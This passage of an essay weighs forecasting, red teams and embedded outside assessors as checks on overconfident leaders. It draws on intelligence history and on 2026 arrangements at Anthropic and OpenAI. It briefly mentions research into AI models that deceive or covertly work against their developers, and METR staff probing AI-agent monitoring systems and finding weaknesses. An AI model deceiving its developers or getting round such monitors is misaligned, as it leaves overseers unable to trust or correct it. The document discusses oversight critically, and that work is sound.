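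Distant events raise a similar problem, since decisions must be made long before the outcome is known. Ezra Karger and colleagues have proposed paying people for accurately predicting what another group of good forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think hard about the year 2100, but it rewards agreement even when both groups have the same blind spot.

Good average calibration can also hide mistakes where they matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million settled questions from four platforms generally matched how often things happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good record in one subject also does not always carry over to others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that people who predicted AI's technical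 progress well did worse on politics and culture.

Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. If a panel gives a release a 30% chance of leading to a serious attack, and the company responds by fixing the weakness, no attack happens and the panel looks alarmist. The usual solution is to ask a conditional question, such as "If the company releases this model in March with its present safeguards, will there be an attack by June?", and to cancel it if the company does something else.

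Conditional questions can still mislead. Suppose a company has 100 models, 50 with a 2% chance of causing an accident and 50 with a 20% chance. The staff know roughly which are which, and the company releases all of the safer models and half of the others. Of the 75 released models, 8% cause an accident, so outsiders who forecast 8% "if released" are perfectly calibrated. But if the company released everything, the rate would be 11%. The 8% forecast is accurate only while the company holds back some of the riskier models, so a leader who uses it to justify overruling his safety staff makes it inaccurate. Alexander lists conditional questions first among the things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

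A leader can also ignore the score. Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention a crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement. Sixty percent of the interviewees said yes, and others feared analysts would treat it as a formality. A board could ask the same of a chief executive. Before each release, he would write down his probabilities of a few specific failures within six months, alongside forecasts from a panel he hadn't chosen, and explain any large gap. After several releases, the board would have a record of his calibration, at least on the more common failures.

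Asking leaders to write down numerical forecasts would cost almost nothing, so it is telling that few organisations do anything like it. Lawyers would object to a document in which the chief executive puts the chance of serious harm at 4%, because a court might read it later. The executive might also write what he thinks the board wants to see, but numerical forecasts can be checked against what happens, unlike a statement such as "we take safety extremely seriously".

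## Red teams and outside assessors as a check on confident leaders

A red team attacks a plan, system or conclusion to find its faults. This gives a confident leader reasons to doubt his own estimate, whereas a forecasting tournament gives him a second one. The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which some officers played the Soviet side. Outside assessors do similar work but belong to another organisation.

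For red teams and outside assessors to work as a check, someone must be assigned to challenge the leader, so that criticism doesn't depend on a volunteer's courage. The critics need access to what the leader knows, or he can reply that they haven't seen the evidence. They also need a way to reach whoever makes the decision, and enough protection that they don't soften their findings to keep their jobs.

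### Governments' experience

Israel's failure in 1973 shows what happens when dissent has no route to senior leaders. Days before Egypt and Syria attacked, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant, wrote two memos arguing that a large Egyptian exercise near the Suez Canal was cover for war. His superior did not send them on. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons to counter Israel's air force, and he still thought war unlikely the day before it began.

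After an official inquiry, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, who once ran the agency's research division, wrote in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution that the department's staff are experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and that their memos go straight to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. The staff also write papers about sudden changes that nobody else expects.

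Israeli news outlets later reported that the department's head had sent warnings about Hamas in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023. If so, commanders kept believing that Hamas did not want a war even though the department had a duty to challenge that view, access to the intelligence and a way to reach them. A department that must always argue the other side will also warn of many things that never happen, so its readers learn to discount it.

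The CIA created its Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. George Tenet, the agency's director, wanted a few people who would think unconventionally and make senior officials uncomfortable. Micah Zenko, who interviewed members for the book *Red Team* (2015), describes short memos by analysts who mostly weren't terrorism specialists. The memos explored what might happen, so they are hard to check against what did happen. One that WikiLeaks published in 2010 suggested ways to keep up French and German support for the war in Afghanistan, and did not challenge anyone's conclusion.

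In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that analysts had been so sure Iraq possessed banned weapons that they had not used their existing procedures for challenging assumptions. That December, Congress passed a law requiring the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies carried out alternative analysis, also called "red-team analysis" in the law, and to name someone to whom analysts could take complaints about political pressure. But the law requires the agencies to do such analysis only "as appropriate", and it does not require anyone to act on the results.

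A red team can also be more overconfident than the people it criticises. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. Team B thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The group's members were sincere but not neutral, because they already believed that the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat.

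We know little about whether red teams and similar methods improve intelligence. Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce reported for RAND in 2016 that American agencies had made little effort to measure whether their techniques for challenging analysis worked. In 2018 Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues argued that a technique designed to reduce one bias can create the opposite one. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were already underconfident, and a red team might have made them more so.

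Red teams are also easy to close. The US Army opened a red-team school at Fort Leavenworth in 2004 and shut it in 2021. In 1983, Pope John Paul II cut back a much older check, the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, an official who argued against proposed saints. He went on to proclaim 482 saints, compared with 98 by the other popes of the 20th century. But he also wanted more saints, so the increase doesn't show how many the old office would have blocked.

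### Assigned and sincere dissent

Laboratory experiments offer better evidence than these histories about whether criticism helps, though the decisions involved were less important. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in which people solved problems, usually in business. Some received only an expert's recommendation, some also heard a devil's advocate criticise it, and others also heard a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. People who heard a devil's advocate generally made better decisions than those given only the recommendation. Hearing a rival plan had no clear advantage over either of the other methods.

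The devil's advocate in these experiments criticised a plan that the participants had not written and would not have to carry out. A chief executive who has spent two years on a model is probably harder to persuade. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups using structured conflict made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, but were less satisfied and less willing to work together again.

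In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which someone sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone only played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions. In one of the experiments, the devil's advocate made people think of more arguments for what they already believed. Listeners who know that a colleague was told to disagree don't need to consider whether he is right.

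Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with about 200 employees and managers. Groups tended to look for information that supported the choice they had already made. Real disagreement in the group reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

None of these experiments measured overconfidence directly, but a 1980 study by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff did. Participants answered general knowledge questions and wrote down reasons for or against their answers. Writing reasons against an answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing reasons in favour did not. A leader could therefore get some of the benefit of a red team by writing down how he might be wrong, though an overconfident leader may not think he needs to.

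A company that wants useful criticism should therefore look for people who already doubt its plans instead of assigning the role of critic to someone who agrees with them. Team B shows a risk of this method, because pessimists may be more likely to become critics, just as optimists are more likely to become founders.

### Testing a model and challenging a leader

In AI, "red teaming" usually means trying to make a model misbehave. This can reveal a fault that a leader overlooked, but it doesn't check the leader's judgement unless someone also asks what the tests could have missed.

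Suppose an executive thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that testers would find such a fault 95% of the time. If they find nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 0.3%. A critic thinks the chance was 20% to begin with and that the testers would find a fault only 60% of the time. After the same clean result, she should still think there is about a 9% chance of a fault. Her estimate is more than 30 times his, even though they agree about every test result. To settle the disagreement, someone has to question his assumptions about the model and the tests.

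Outsiders have tested AI models for years but have had little chance to check confident leaders. In survey answers published by Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. OpenAI describes such work as a supplement to its own tests.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of an AI model comes too late, because a model can do harm inside a company long before its release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs. According to Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, tests of a finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

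Outsiders have begun to test AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found weaknesses the companies had not known about. A company can fix such weaknesses without anyone admitting to bad judgement, which may make this kind of criticism easier to accept.

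### What the law requires

Most of the companies' promises are voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. All twelve policies included some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release. Governments have since made some of these promises mandatory, but their requirements for outside testing differ widely.

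| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must outsiders test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | No, but companies had to report red-team results to the government |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Yes for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | No, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
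| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Takes effect in January 2027 | No; it largely follows California's law |

President Biden's 2023 order required developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to report their red-team results, but no model had to pass a test. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Under his own order of June 2026, the government asks for early access to some models, but companies can refuse.

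The EU's code goes furthest. A company that signs it must use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough, or it has looked for evaluators and found none. Signatories are also expected to let staff challenge decisions about serious risks and not to punish those who raise concerns, so the code covers criticism of leaders as well as tests of models. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the riskiest models.

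California requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and to follow it. An executive can still approve a weak framework, but can't quietly ignore it. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't give them the same protection if they go to a private assessor such as METR.

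New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed the ban. Developers will instead have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state will therefore learn about some bad decisions, but developers will still decide which models to release.

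### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside assessors work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The table compares three of the arrangements that followed.

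| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks of Anthropic's models | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| What the company can hold back | Sensitive information in categories set beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

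EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it decides what falls into the categories it may redact. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away.

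*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR had better terms for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers which important evidence Anthropic had removed. Readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust, although many wanted an outside assessor so that they would not have to trust the company.

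OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the work.

Transluce can also send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which otherwise depends largely on executives' reports. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the public will learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

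OpenAI also chose METR and Goodfire as assessors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for a period before publication, and the company can ask assessors to delay their reports.

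NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee who wanted to warn Apollo that an executive was ignoring a danger would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

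Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its caution is reasonable, since rushing access could lead to leaks of valuable or dangerous information. But OpenAI decides how quickly to widen access, and an executive who is sure the company's safeguards work will see little need to hurry.

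Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. However, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Donors committed around $71 million to it in six months of 2026. METR would therefore lose its access, but not its funding, if it lost Anthropic's goodwill.

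### The October dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned whether employees can safely talk to outside assessors. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called the reason a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

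Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

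Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press. They argue that if OpenAI now punishes conduct that was normal a month earlier, its remaining staff can't tell what is allowed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments.

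Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce its confidentiality rules, and an employer often can't discuss a dismissal in detail without risking a lawsuit. The researchers know what they shared, but they have reason to describe it favourably. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who work with assessors now have more reason to say too little. A clear public rule about what they may tell an assessor would make them less afraid to speak, without burdening the company much.

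### Has any of this changed a decision?

The best-documented effect of outside assessment was on OpenAI's tests, not on its decision to release a model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, in August 2025, it asked outsiders to review how it had tested whether criminals could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. In the report it published with the model, OpenAI said it had acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its reviewers, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent, and explained why it had not adopted the rest.

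That shows that outsiders can give a chief executive better evidence, but not that they can talk him out of something he wants to do. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own staff's tests, and no outside assessor is known to have had a part in the decision.

METR's work at Anthropic is a more ambiguous case. Five days after METR said Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, the company told investors that it had. The timing suggests that METR influenced the disclosure, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It had also seen METR's findings before the public did, so we can't tell from the dates what its managers would have written without those findings.

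In at least one well-documented case, a government red team's findings reached the decision-maker. In 2011 the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, Michael Leiter, asked analysts who had not worked on the search for Osama bin Laden to review the evidence that he was in a compound in Pakistan. Some CIA analysts were about 95% sure he was there, while the lowest estimate in Leiter's group was about 40%. President Obama later described the odds as roughly even. The red team made him less certain, but he still ordered the raid, which was reasonable if he thought a 40% chance was worth the risk.

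Decisions to release a model could work the same way, in which case an unchanged decision would not mean that the assessors had failed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. To measure that influence, a board could ask its chief executive to write down risk estimates before and after reading the assessors' report. If his estimates never changed over many releases, the assessors were either always agreeing with him or never persuading him, and the board could read their reports to see which.
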